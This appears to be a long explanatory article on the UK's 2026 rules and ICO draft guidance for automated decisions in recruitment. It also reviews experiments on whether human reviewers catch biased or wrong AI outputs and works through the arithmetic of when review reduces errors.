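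Employers also cannot rely on "recognised legitimate interest", a legal ground for certain public-interest purposes that does not require them to weigh the effect on individuals. They can still use the ordinary "legitimate interests" ground, which requires them to weigh that effect.

Article 22C sets out four safeguards for solely automated significant decisions. The employer must give applicants information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets the government make further rules by regulation, including rules about these safeguards.

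The ICO's *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection*, an older draft now under review, describes an IT company that marks an aptitude test by machine and uses the scores to eliminate half the candidates, without anyone considering their overall performance. The ICO called this unlawful unless the company could rely on one of the old exceptions. Under the new articles, the company may do it if it uses no special category data, has an ordinary legal ground and provides the four safeguards.

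### The guidance is still a draft

According to *AI and recruitment*, an article by the law firm Edwin Coe, the final guidance was due later in 2026. It had not appeared by 13 November, when *AdTech 3.0* (2026), an ICO report on online advertising, listed guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions is also unfinished. Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the regulator to prepare it, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*. On 2 November 2026, Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* still carried an article on what to expect from the code. The same issue reports that a new Information Commission has replaced the ICO, so the Commission will finish both texts.

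Employers therefore have to work from the draft. The ICO uses "must" in its guidance for legal requirements and "should" for good practice, as Rijo notes in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026). Most of the guidance described below is good practice.

### When a person is really involved

For human involvement to be meaningful, the ICO expects someone who:

- assesses the decision at a point where this can still affect the outcome;
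- can influence the outcome;
- has the discretion and authority to change it;
- has the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks; and
- takes into account the data and factors behind the decision.

This is close to the Article 29 Working Party's test, but the ICO is more specific about timing and coverage. The person must act before the employer applies the decision, and should meet these criteria for every decision. Spot checks aren't enough, because they would miss some applicants. Designing the software doesn't count either, since the designer never considers an actual applicant. The employer should also keep a record of how the person took part.

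The ICO gives an example of a decision with meaningful human involvement. A clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late several times, and a human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning.

Some rejections by software fall outside the rules because the ICO does not regard them as decisions. Many employers ask yes-or-no questions at the start of an application, such as whether the person has the right to work in Britain. Software that rejects everyone who answers no applies a rule already set by a person, without evaluating anything, according to the ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies*.

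That is a sensible way to keep trivial filters out of the law, but applicants can still lose a job by answering a screening question wrongly. Someone whose visa is about to change may not know which box to tick. In its older draft, the ICO warned that automation could lead to a person being wrongly judged unable to work in Britain. The attorney general of Massachusetts objected to Earnest's green card requirement, which was also a fixed rule. Employers should check whom these questions exclude, even if Article 22C does not require it.

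### What a rejected applicant can ask for

The first safeguard, information, must be about the person's own case. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says that a general privacy notice is not enough. Applicants need to know how the employer reached the decision, which factors contributed, whether it involved profiling and how to challenge it. A useful rejection might tell the applicant that the software ranked them 412th of 2,000, mainly because it found no experience of managing a budget. The employer should use a system that keeps an audit trail of the main steps so that it can produce such explanations.

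Applicants can then make representations, for example that they ran a charity shop with a budget of £200,000. They can also obtain human intervention, which is review on request after the decision. The ICO distinguishes this from human involvement, which comes before the decision. The reviewer should meet much the same standard as a person involved beforehand, and should also have training on bias and consider any new evidence from the applicant.

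Applicants must be able to start a human review themselves, so spot checks do not meet this requirement. If reviewers regularly change the decisions that people contest, the ICO suggests looking for a fault in the system.

The employer must respond to a challenge within one month, or three if the case is complex. That may be reasonable for a credit limit, but an employer can fill a job in a month. In its older draft, the ICO wanted employers to correct errors before anyone lost their chance in the recruitment round. An employer could do this by keeping a few interview places free until the first challenges have come in.

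### What employers believed and what the ICO found

For *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO gathered evidence between March 2025 and January 2026 from employers that volunteered to talk to it. Pannone Corporate's *Making automated decisions during recruitment* puts their number at 37. The study was not an audit, and the ICO named no employers or tools. The study examined procedures rather than outcomes, so it cannot show how many good applicants the software rejected. Employers with something to hide had little reason to volunteer, so practice elsewhere may be worse.

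According to the ICO's *Key findings*, the employers used the tools mainly for jobs with many applicants and for graduates with short CVs. The software scored CVs, written answers, interview transcripts and behaviour in games. Some tools analysed language and tone of speech in video interviews to predict personality. In one example, a company receives about 10,000 applications for 100 training places and gives a personality assessment to everyone who meets the basic requirements.

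Most employers described this as decision support. They told the ICO that hiring managers had to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and select candidates by hand. But the evidence often suggested that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. The ICO's chapter on this finding, *Meaningful human involvement*, describes a manager trained to review every candidate. The tool marks candidates green, amber or red. The manager reads the green applications and some of the amber ones, but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers these rejections solely automated.

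So the same manager can make a real decision about a candidate who is hired but only a token one about someone who is rejected. An employer that checks only the files of people it hired will find careful human review in all of them and miss the token decisions.

The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 human resources and recruitment professionals in Britain by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. This is hard to reconcile with the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), an assessment of the draft guidance's likely effects, which reports that 1% of businesses handling digital personal data said they used automated decisions in 2024, rising to 10% of large ones. The ICO suggests reported use is low because many systems keep some human involvement. Another explanation, from the ICO's own study, is that employers don't recognise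 an automated decision when they make one.

Most employers had not provided the safeguards because they thought the rules did not apply. The ICO's *Transparency and safeguards* describes a privacy policy stating only that screening "may be automated". Another employer told rejected candidates that they could ask for human intervention but had no process for handling such requests. Only two employers offered human review of decisions, as a general way of settling disputes. Employers almost always said that rejected candidates rarely queried decisions. The ICO could not explain why, but few people will contest an automated decision they don't know about.

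The impact assessments were often poor. Several employers had none. According to the ICO's *DPIAs*, others had left the risk section empty or identified no risks, and most of these assessments recorded no advice from the data protection officer. In one case, a single member of the legal team wrote, reviewed and approved the document. Another employer answered "unsure" when asked whether the tool made automated decisions and rated the remaining risk "very high", then started using the tool without reducing the risk or consulting the ICO.

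Employers' practice on bias was better. Many asked developers about their tests or ran trials, and some reviewed results for bias every month, according to the ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination*. Most tools had an optional question about demographic characteristics, which employers used for monitoring, not selection. But in one of the case studies, the employer never checked how often staff offered a job to someone with a red score, so it could not tell whether they ever disagreed with the tool.

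The ICO asked employers either to ensure meaningful human involvement for every candidate at every stage or to accept that they make automated decisions and provide the safeguards. It also asked developers to review how they design and market their tools. *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), the ICO's press release on the study, called on businesses generally to review their recruitment but announced no fines.

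### AI agents

Unlike a ranking tool, which does one thing, an AI agent carries out a series of tasks with little supervision. A recruitment agent might search for candidates, message them, ask follow-up questions and book interviews. On 8 October 2026 the ICO opened a call for evidence on how data protection law applies to agents. Automated decisions are one of its six themes. The ICO accepted responses until 20 November and will use them for the code of practice, according to Rijo. The 37-page document sets out what the ICO expects but is not binding.

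Richard Nevinson, director of technology regulation at the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance", as Heaton reports in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (2026). Companies remain responsible even when the technology acts by itself, according to Hodge's *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* (2026).

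AI agents make it harder for employers to identify where decisions are made. Suppose an agent contacts 400 people, drops 150 who do not reply within a day and another 200 whose answers it rates as weak, and presents the remaining 50 to a recruiter. The recruiter may read all 50 carefully and still have no part in the other 350 outcomes. Dropping people for late replies may be a fixed rule, if a person set it, but rating answers as weak is an evaluation. The employer would need the agent to record each person it drops and why, and would have to limit which of these steps the agent can take alone.

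### An impact assessment for 2,000 CVs

Suppose an employer with ten vacancies for branch managers receives 2,000 CVs. It has bought a tool that scores each CV against the job description and ranks them. A recruiter sees the top 100 on a dashboard, reads them and invites 30 people to interview. The recruiter then clicks a button that sends a rejection email to the 1,900 applicants ranked below the top 100.

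The impact assessment should first describe how the data move through the process and where decisions occur. The recruiter decides about the top 100 after reading their CVs. The decision about the other 1,900 occurs when the tool ranks them 101st or lower, because nobody considers their applications after that and the recruiter's click only sends the email. The ICO reached the same conclusion about an almost identical case, in which a hiring manager invites the highest-ranked candidates and rejects the rest by hand without considering every application.

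The tool has to evaluate all 2,000 CVs to determine who is 101st. The employer could object that a person chose the number 100, just as a person sets a yes-or-no question, but that number does not determine how the candidates are ranked.

The employer then has the two options that the ICO offers. If recruiters read the 1,900 CVs before rejecting anyone, at four minutes each, this takes:

1,900 × 4 minutes = 7,600 minutes ≈ 127 hours

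Three recruiters could do it in just over a week. If the employer instead accepts that the rejections are automated, it must explain 1,900 decisions and review any that applicants contest. If 2% of the rejected applicants ask for a review and each review takes half an hour, the 38 reviews take 19 hours.

For ten management jobs, reading every application is feasible, because it takes less than 13 hours per vacancy. For a graduate scheme with 20,000 applicants it would take more than 1,300 hours, so automated rejection with good checks is more realistic. In an example of that size from the ICO's older draft, software screens 20,000 applicants for minimum criteria with 99.9% accuracy and probably eliminates 20 suitable people. Those people can spot the mistake because they know whether they have the required degree. Review on request protects applicants less when software ranks them, because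 someone ranked 412th cannot know whether the 411 others were better.

### Checks on the ranking

Whichever option it chooses, the employer needs to know how good the ranking is. The ICO wants the assessment to explain any relevant variation or margin of error in the tool's performance. These checks would provide the figures, with invented results:

| Check | Result | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters grade the top 100 and a random 150 of the other CVs, mixed together and without scores | Suitable: 60 of the 100 and 18 of the 150 | Find out what the tool missed in the 18 |
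| Submit 50 CVs a second time in a different file format | Scores change by up to 3 points | Fix the fault and read every CV within 3 points of the cut-off |
| Compare how often men and women reach the top 100 | 72 of 1,200 men, 28 of 800 women | Look for the cause before using the ranking |
| Add a union post or a gap due to illness to test CVs | Union posts lower the score | Remove such details before scoring |

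In the first check, 12% of the sampled CVs were suitable, which suggests about 228 of the 1,900 were. The margin of error is about five percentage points, so the true number is probably between 130 and 320. Even a perfect ranking would have left out about 188 suitable applicants, because there were about 288 in total and the dashboard had only 100 places. The tool gave 40 of those places to unsuitable people, so it left out 40 more suitable applicants than it had to. A sample cannot identify those 40, but the employer can use it to learn what the tool overlooks and correct it.

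In the third check, the tool shows 6% of men and 3.5% of women, a ratio of 0.58. The difference is about 2.5 standard deviations, so chance is an unlikely explanation. One possible cause is that the tool marks down career breaks. The employer would get these figures from the optional demographic question, so they could be misleading if many people skip it.

A ratio above 0.80 would not rule out unlawful discrimination in Britain, because the Equality Act contains no such threshold. When the ICO audited developers of recruitment tools in 2024, it found that many used this American threshold to measure bias. *Nine takeaways for employment lawyers from the ICO’s recent audit outcomes report*, an article by the barristers' chambers Cloisters, calls this worrying.

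If the employer cannot explain or reduce the gap between men and women, the remaining risk is high and the employer must consult the regulator before using the tool. The employer with the "very high" rating failed to do so.

### Who reviews, and what the log records

Trained recruiters should read the 1,900 CVs and be able to add anyone to the interview list without asking the manager who wants the vacancy filled quickly. They should form a view of each applicant before seeing the score, to guard against automation bias, which researchers have tested for in recruiters. If an applicant contests a rejection, a recruiter who did not work on that vacancy should decide. The data protection officer should advise on the assessment and check a sample of closed cases.

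An entry in the review log might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Applicant and vacancy | Applicant 1187, branch manager |
| Tool and settings | Version 3.2, job profile of 4 May, top 100 shown |
| Output | Score 58, rank 412 |
| Reviewer | Recruiter 7, last trained in March |
| Times | CV opened at 10:02, decision saved at 10:07 |
| Material read | CV and covering letter |
| View before seeing the score | Invite |
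| Final decision | Invite (override) |
| Reason | Tool did not count experience of running a charity shop |
| Later challenge and result | None |

If reviewers record their view before seeing the score, the employer can count how often they change their minds afterwards. If recruiters first want to invite 200 of the 1,900 candidates and end up inviting five, the tool is still making most of the decisions.

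If nobody reviewed an application, the log should record that fact, the explanation sent to the applicant, any request for review and the date of the reply. The older draft also recommends counting challenges on grounds of fairness.

### The case for the reform

The ICO describes the reform as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*). Supporters expect faster and more consistent decisions. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) adds that organisations can audit and improve an automated system's criteria, while human decisions vary more. Employers in the study reported that they hired faster, that candidates did better in the final stages and that new staff stayed longer. The ICO did not verify these claims.

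The old law also suited recruitment badly. Many employers relied on consent or contract as their general legal ground for using applicants' data, but the ICO considers both unlikely to be appropriate in most recruitment. The similar exceptions that allowed automated decisions were just as hard to use. An employer that admitted to automating rejections was therefore probably breaking the law, while one that had a manager click to approve them could claim that a person had decided.

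The new articles give employers less reason to pretend that a person made the decision. An employer can now say openly that software rejected an applicant, provided that the employer explains why and offers a review. If employers then replace token reviews with honest explanations, applicants will be better off than they were under a ban that many employers did not think applied to them.

### Objections from rights groups and Parliament

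The objections are mainly about whether people can use a right of challenge. Of the 1,900 rejected applicants, perhaps 38 would ask for a review. If those 38 were no more likely to be suitable than the other rejected applicants, about five of the 228 suitable people would get a review.

People who get no proper answer from an employer can complain to the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), but critics doubt that this helps. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports accusations that the ICO ignored thousands of complaints, a description of its new system for sorting complaints as a "digital bin", and a threat of legal action.

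Before the reform, the campaign group Privacy International raised other concerns in *AI-powered employment practices*, its response to the ICO's older draft on recruitment. It asked the regulator to do more to make recruiters' use of AI transparent and explainable. It was also concerned about the involvement of outside suppliers and the use of candidates' data to train models. The new articles partly meet the request for transparency, because applicants must now receive information about each automated decision, but they do little about suppliers or model training.

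Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026. Its criticism extends beyond the wording of four articles to AI in general. The committee found that AI systems are opaque and that people are often unaware that AI affects them. It also called the legal landscape "patchy and confused". It wants a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and bans on the most dangerous uses. Privacy Laws & Business reported that no AI bill had appeared by early November.

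The committee also thinks that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to identify risks. In recruitment, for example, the ICO holds employers accountable and criticises those that refer candidates to the developer's privacy policy. But it also found that most impact assessments described only vaguely how the purchased tool worked, and suggested that developers know much more than their customers. A large employer that demands test results before buying may get them, but a small firm that hires five people a year will probably have to accept what the developer offers.

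According to the ICO, 91% of adults in Britain are concerned about computers making important decisions about them without human input. In its research on recruitment, however, people were generally comfortable with software that filters CVs and more wary of online behavioural assessments. That distinction is reasonable, because an applicant can see what is wrong with a CV score more easily than with a personality profile.

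### European enforcement in 2027

An employer that recruits in both Britain and the EU must now follow two sets of rules. In the EU, ranking the 2,000 CVs would still need one of the three exceptions in Article 22. The contract exception would be hard to use, because 2,000 CVs are far fewer than the tens of thousands in the Article 29 Working Party's example. The developer could also face claims, because a score that an employer draws on strongly may itself be a decision under the SCHUFA ruling.

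On 11 November 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) chose automated decisions in recruitment as the topic of its sixth coordinated enforcement action, in which national authorities examine the same issue together. The action will start during 2027, and authorities can choose whether to take part. Those that do will look at tools that screen candidates, including those that use AI. They will focus on the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the related right of access, which lets rejected applicants ask how the software assessed them.

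## Experiments on whether reviewers catch wrong outputs

A recruiter can meet the ICO's test of meaningful involvement and still reject good applicants, because authority, training and information do not guarantee that a reviewer will notice a mistake. To find out how often people notice, some researchers have deliberately given them biased or wrong recommendations, and others have studied the records of companies and public offices.

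Reviewers can accept a wrong output, often because of automation bias. They can also override a correct one, perhaps because of algorithm aversion, a distrust of software even when it is more accurate than the person using it.

### Early results in both directions

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 companies that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could make exceptions. New employees stayed about 15% longer once the companies used the test, and the managers who made the most exceptions hired people who left sooner. If those managers had noticed strengths that the test missed, their hires should have stayed longer. However, length of stay is only one measure of a good hire.

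De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found a more favourable result in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault made the software display some wrong scores. The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

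Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help where people working alone were better than the AI, and to hurt where the AI was better. The losses were mainly in tasks that, like review, involved making a decision.

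This pattern probably explains why the two earlier studies differ. The hiring test was better than the managers at predicting how long hires would stay, so the managers' exceptions usually led to worse hires. The call workers had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could see when a score did not fit that information.

A tool's effect on decisions can also fade. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites 2018 research by Stevenson, which found that judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a new risk tool and later drifted back. A company that tests its reviewers only in the first month could therefore get a misleading result.

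### Choosing candidates with a biased AI

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people correct an AI that prefers candidates of one race. They analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 people in the United States, recruited online. In each round, a participant read a job description and five CVs and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified, and participants who avoided that candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

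Participants completed the first round without AI. In the other three, they saw AI recommendations that the researchers had made neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. A severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The researchers based the moderate bias on tests of real language models.

For well-paid jobs, the estimated chance that a participant chose more white candidates was:

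| Recommendations | Chance of choosing more white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderately in favour of white candidates | 75% |
| Only white candidates | 90% |
| Moderately in favour of the other group | 25% |
| Only the other group | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants favoured each group about as often as it did. Even those who rated the recommendations as poor often followed them. When the AI recommended only the non-white group for well-paid jobs, these participants became about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly white candidates.

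The experiment is strong evidence that reviewers can pass on a bias they do not seem to have themselves, but weaker evidence that they would accept a bad candidate. The four main candidates were about equally good, so following the AI was a reasonable way to break a tie, and nobody could see the bias in a single round. Many participants may also have read carelessly. The researchers discarded 15% of the original rounds because the participant had chosen the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended.

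### Professionals who ignored useful advice

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023.

The applicants were 528 real people who had earlier completed two tasks. In one, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. In the other, they received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back. Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants, either to hire or to lend to, and earned more if the chosen applicant had done well. The professionals could see each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score.

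About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model, which ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" model, which used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

| | Lending: average points repaid | Hiring: average sums completed |
|---|---|---|
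| No AI | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Fair model, professionals' choices | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Fair model, if they had always followed it | 114.9 | 61.2 |
| Generic model, professionals' choices | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Generic model, if they had always followed it | 119.8 | 64.8 |

Without AI, the professionals did about as well as chance, and they did no better with it. Even when a model's output clearly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, according to *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The researchers concluded that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

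Yet the generic model's bias still affected the results. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair model they favoured neither sex, and with the generic model they favoured men and discriminated against Italians. A small influence in one direction, repeated over thousands of choices, can change which group does better even if reviewers often disagree with the software, so a high override rate does not prove that reviewers are correcting a bias.

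The advantage of following the models may be smaller than it appears in the table, because the researchers did not test the models on a separate set of applicants. Adding up numbers is also a poor proxy for the work in most jobs.

In interviews afterwards, participants said they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Professionals often put their company's interests before fairness, according to EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025).

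Participants in the American experiment followed the AI closely, while the European professionals often ignored it. The Americans had little time and no clear reason to prefer one qualified candidate to another. The Europeans had money at stake and a warning about the generic model, and they had stated their own preferences before seeing any applicants. But the researchers had deliberately given them the same facts as the models, so, unlike the call workers in Allegheny County, they could not compare a score with other evidence.

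### Results from 2026

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied real recruitment at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, the system has first shown them a list of 100 AI-recommended candidates, which they can use or skip. The study covers 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025.

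Kaya and Bogers compared women's chance of selection with men's, using the same kind of ratio as the approval ratio for loans.

| Candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| AI's top recommendations, with no human selection | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Contacted by recruiters who used the list and then searched themselves | 0.85 |

The recruiters who used the list improved on it in two steps. The people they contacted from the list had a ratio of 0.79, and those they later found through their own searches had a ratio of 0.88. This is the most encouraging recent result for human review, and it comes from real vacancies. But recruiters chose when to use the list, partly based on how difficult the vacancy seemed, so the vacancies where they used it may have differed from the others from the start. The ratio also does not show whether the recruiters contacted the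 best people.

They could also add candidates of their own, rather than only approve or reject what the AI proposed. A reviewer who sees only the 100 highest-ranked CVs cannot correct the AI's omissions in this way.

In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. Some could consult a chatbot secretly programmed to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports that across three experiments with more than 1,300 participants, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong, than among people who had no AI. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in one experiment with 359 people, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

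If the chatbot is right with probability *p*, these figures imply that it improves accuracy on average when:

25p > 15(1 − p), or p > 37.5%

An assistant could therefore be wrong more often than right and still raise a team's average accuracy. But when it gets an applicant's file wrong, the reviewer is less likely to reach the right answer than without the assistant.

In another study, researchers chose a language model that was usually wrong on the questions they asked. Participants without AI answered 27% of the questions correctly, and those with it answered 9%, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. Paying for correct answers raised the score of the group with AI to 16%.

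Language models can write a persuasive reason for a wrong result. People often take fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy, according to research cited in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). A loan officer who reads a well-written summary of an application may therefore feel no need to open the bank statements.

### When review creates more errors than it corrects

Suppose software rejects 1,000 applicants, and 80 of the rejections are wrong. A reviewer reads every file and reverses 30% of the wrong rejections and 5% of the right ones:

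- errors corrected: 0.30 × 80 = 24
- errors created: 0.05 × 920 = 46

The review increases the number of errors from 80 to 102, made up of 56 wrongful rejections and 46 wrongful acceptances. The reviewer has some skill, being six times as likely to reverse a wrongful rejection as a correct one. But there are 11.5 times as many correct rejections, so the reviewer wrongly reverses more rejections than they correctly reverse.

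Let *w* be the share of rejections that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong rejections that the reviewer reverses, and *f* the share of right rejections that the reviewer reverses. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

w × h > (1 − w) × f

Dividing both sides by w × f gives the break-even condition:

h / f > (1 − w) / w

In the example, *h*/*f* is 6, but it would have to exceed 11.5 for the review to do more good than harm. A reviewer who catches 30% of the wrong rejections would therefore have to reverse no more than 2.6% of the correct ones.

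Only about a third of the reviewer's overrides were correct, but the override rate would not reveal this problem. The reviewer reverses 70 of the 1,000 rejections, or 7%, which is close to the true error rate of 8%, so a manager who compared the two figures might conclude that the review was working well.

The same reviewer does worse as the software gets better:

| Wrong rejections per 1,000 | Corrected | Created | Change in total errors |
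|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 49 | 43 more |
| 80 | 24 | 46 | 22 more |
| 200 | 60 | 40 | 20 fewer |

People may also pay less attention when the AI is good. Kaya and Bogers cite a study by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did better with a lower-quality AI, and did worse than inexperienced recruiters with a higher-quality one.

Shaw and Nave's participants overrode 20.2% of the wrong advice and 7.3% of the right advice they received on reasoning puzzles. A reviewer with the same rates would reduce errors only if more than about 27% of the software's decisions were wrong. Few companies would knowingly use software with that error rate, though the threshold is only a rough indication because reviewing loan files differs from solving reasoning puzzles.

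AI reviewers can also misjudge outputs. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgments by language models that checked other AI systems' work on compliance tasks. When the work came with an elaborate record of how the system had produced it, some of the checking models became more likely to reject correct work. A company that measured only how many errors its AI reviewer caught would not notice these wrongful rejections.

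### When a wrongful rejection costs more

Counting errors treats a wrongful rejection and a wrongful acceptance as equally bad. If they cost *R* and *A* respectively, review reduces the total cost when:

w × h × R > (1 − w) × f × A

In the example, 24 × *R* must exceed 46 × *A*, so a wrongful rejection must cost more than about 1.9 times as much as a wrongful acceptance. If it costs three times as much, the errors cost 240 units before the review (80 × 3) and 214 afterwards (56 × 3 + 46). The review is then worthwhile if the reviewer's time costs less than 26 units, even though the review increases the number of errors.

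Whether the review is worthwhile depends on whose losses the company counts. Suppose a lender loses £3,000 on a bad loan and misses out on £500 of profit when it refuses a good borrower. The review then gains the lender £12,000 and costs it £138,000, so the lender has a financial reason to abandon the review. But if each wrongly refused applicant also loses £6,000, for instance because a house purchase falls through, the total benefit rises to £156,000 and exceeds the cost. This calculation omits the harm a bad loan does to the borrower, which would count against the review.

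The case for review is much stronger for a nursing stay. An insurer that wrongly pays for another week loses that week's fees, but a patient wrongly sent home may fall and end up back in hospital. In recruitment, the harms from the two kinds of error are closer in size. If an employer has 30 interview places and a reviewer gives one to an unsuitable applicant, a suitable applicant may miss out.

An impact assessment should therefore state which harms the company counted and how it weighed them. It should also contain estimates of *w*, *h* and *f* from a random sample that includes cases where the reviewer agreed with the software.

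### Sending only uncertain cases to people

A company can make review more useful with the same reviewers by giving them files that are more likely to contain a mistake. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 rejected applicants scored just below the cut-off, and these include 60 of the 80 wrong rejections. If the same reviewer checks only those 250 files, they correct 18 errors and create about 10, in a quarter of the time. The number of errors falls from 80 to about 72, whereas reviewing all 1,000 files would raise it to 102.

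HIIG, a German research institute, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement matters most in ambiguous cases. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) tested a related idea on scores for scientific papers. The researchers used an AI's assessment of each paper and chose a few aspects for a person to judge as well. With two or three well-chosen aspects, the combined prediction was about as accurate as one based on a full human review. The method worked less well when the researchers chose the aspects on which the AI and the person were expected to disagree most.

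The weakness of reviewing only borderline cases is that scores far from the cut-off can also be wrong. In the earlier credit example, somebody else's debt put an applicant far below the cut-off, so a reviewer who read only borderline cases would never see that file. The company should therefore also review a random sample of the other rejections, and let applicants far below the cut-off ask for a review too.

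### Judging first and giving reasons

Reviewers who form their own view before they see the software's output cannot copy it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this approach in *To Trust or to Think*, as well as two other ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's suggestion. These methods reduced over-reliance on the AI, but people liked them less than easier designs, as *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) also notes. A company that lets its staff choose the screen they find most convenient may therefore end up with the one that is least effective at reducing over-reliance.

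There is good experimental evidence that reviewers are less prone to automation bias when they make their own judgement before seeing the AI's output, but this does little about their own mistakes and preferences. The European professionals who had no AI favoured women and Germans, and chose no better than chance. The Danish recruiters instead looked at the AI's list before they searched, and their final selections were the most balanced in the study.

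There is less evidence on written reasons. In an older laboratory study, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors caused by automation when told they would be accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that companies let reviewers justify their overrides, but their experiment did not test this.

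A badly designed review requirement could make things worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. Tired reviewers will confirm a rejection if that takes one click but overriding it means writing a paragraph. The company should ask for a short reason that refers to something in the file, whichever way the reviewer decides.

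### Test cases, training and smaller caseloads

Airport security software sometimes inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag to see whether the screener notices. A company could do the same by putting files with a known mistake among a reviewer's ordinary cases. This measures *h* directly. To measure *f*, the company also needs files in which experts have confirmed that the rejection was right.

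Planting cases with known errors may also keep reviewers alert. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that people missed 30% of target objects when only 1% of the images contained one, but 7% when half of them did. Wrong loan rejections are often rare too, though a loan file is very different from an image. Reviewers who expect more mistakes may also start to see them where there are none, so the company has to track how often reviewers miss mistakes and how often they flag correct outputs.

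Small tests give rough estimates. If a reviewer catches 30 of 100 planted mistakes, the true rate is probably between 21% and 39%. If the same reviewer wrongly reverses 5 of 100 correct rejections, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%, a range that includes the 2.6% break-even point. It would take about 500 correctly rejected files to tell with reasonable confidence whether the true rate is above or below break-even. A company could reach that number by pooling a whole team's results.

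Current evidence suggests that training works best when people quickly learn whether they were right. Shaw and Nave's participants were much more likely to override wrong advice when they had a financial incentive and received feedback after each answer. The researchers offered both together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. People who review rejections rarely learn in the normal course of their work whether a rejection was correct. Planted cases can provide that feedback, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training with known mistakes. It adds that overrides should not harm an employee's career.

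The evidence for general training on bias is weaker. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' study who took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before reading the CVs made less stereotyped choices than those who took it afterwards. The differences were about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so an employer should not rely on such a test as its main safeguard.

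Nobody can review a medical file in the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors averaged, but there is only indirect evidence on how much accuracy improves when a reviewer gets ten minutes instead of five. At Jobindex, the balance between men and women was better among the candidates whom recruiters examined more closely. It also varied from month to month, and Kaya and Bogers think this may be because the company tells recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods. A company with enough reviewers could find out how much extra time helps in its own cases by giving some of them, chosen at random, half the usual number of files.

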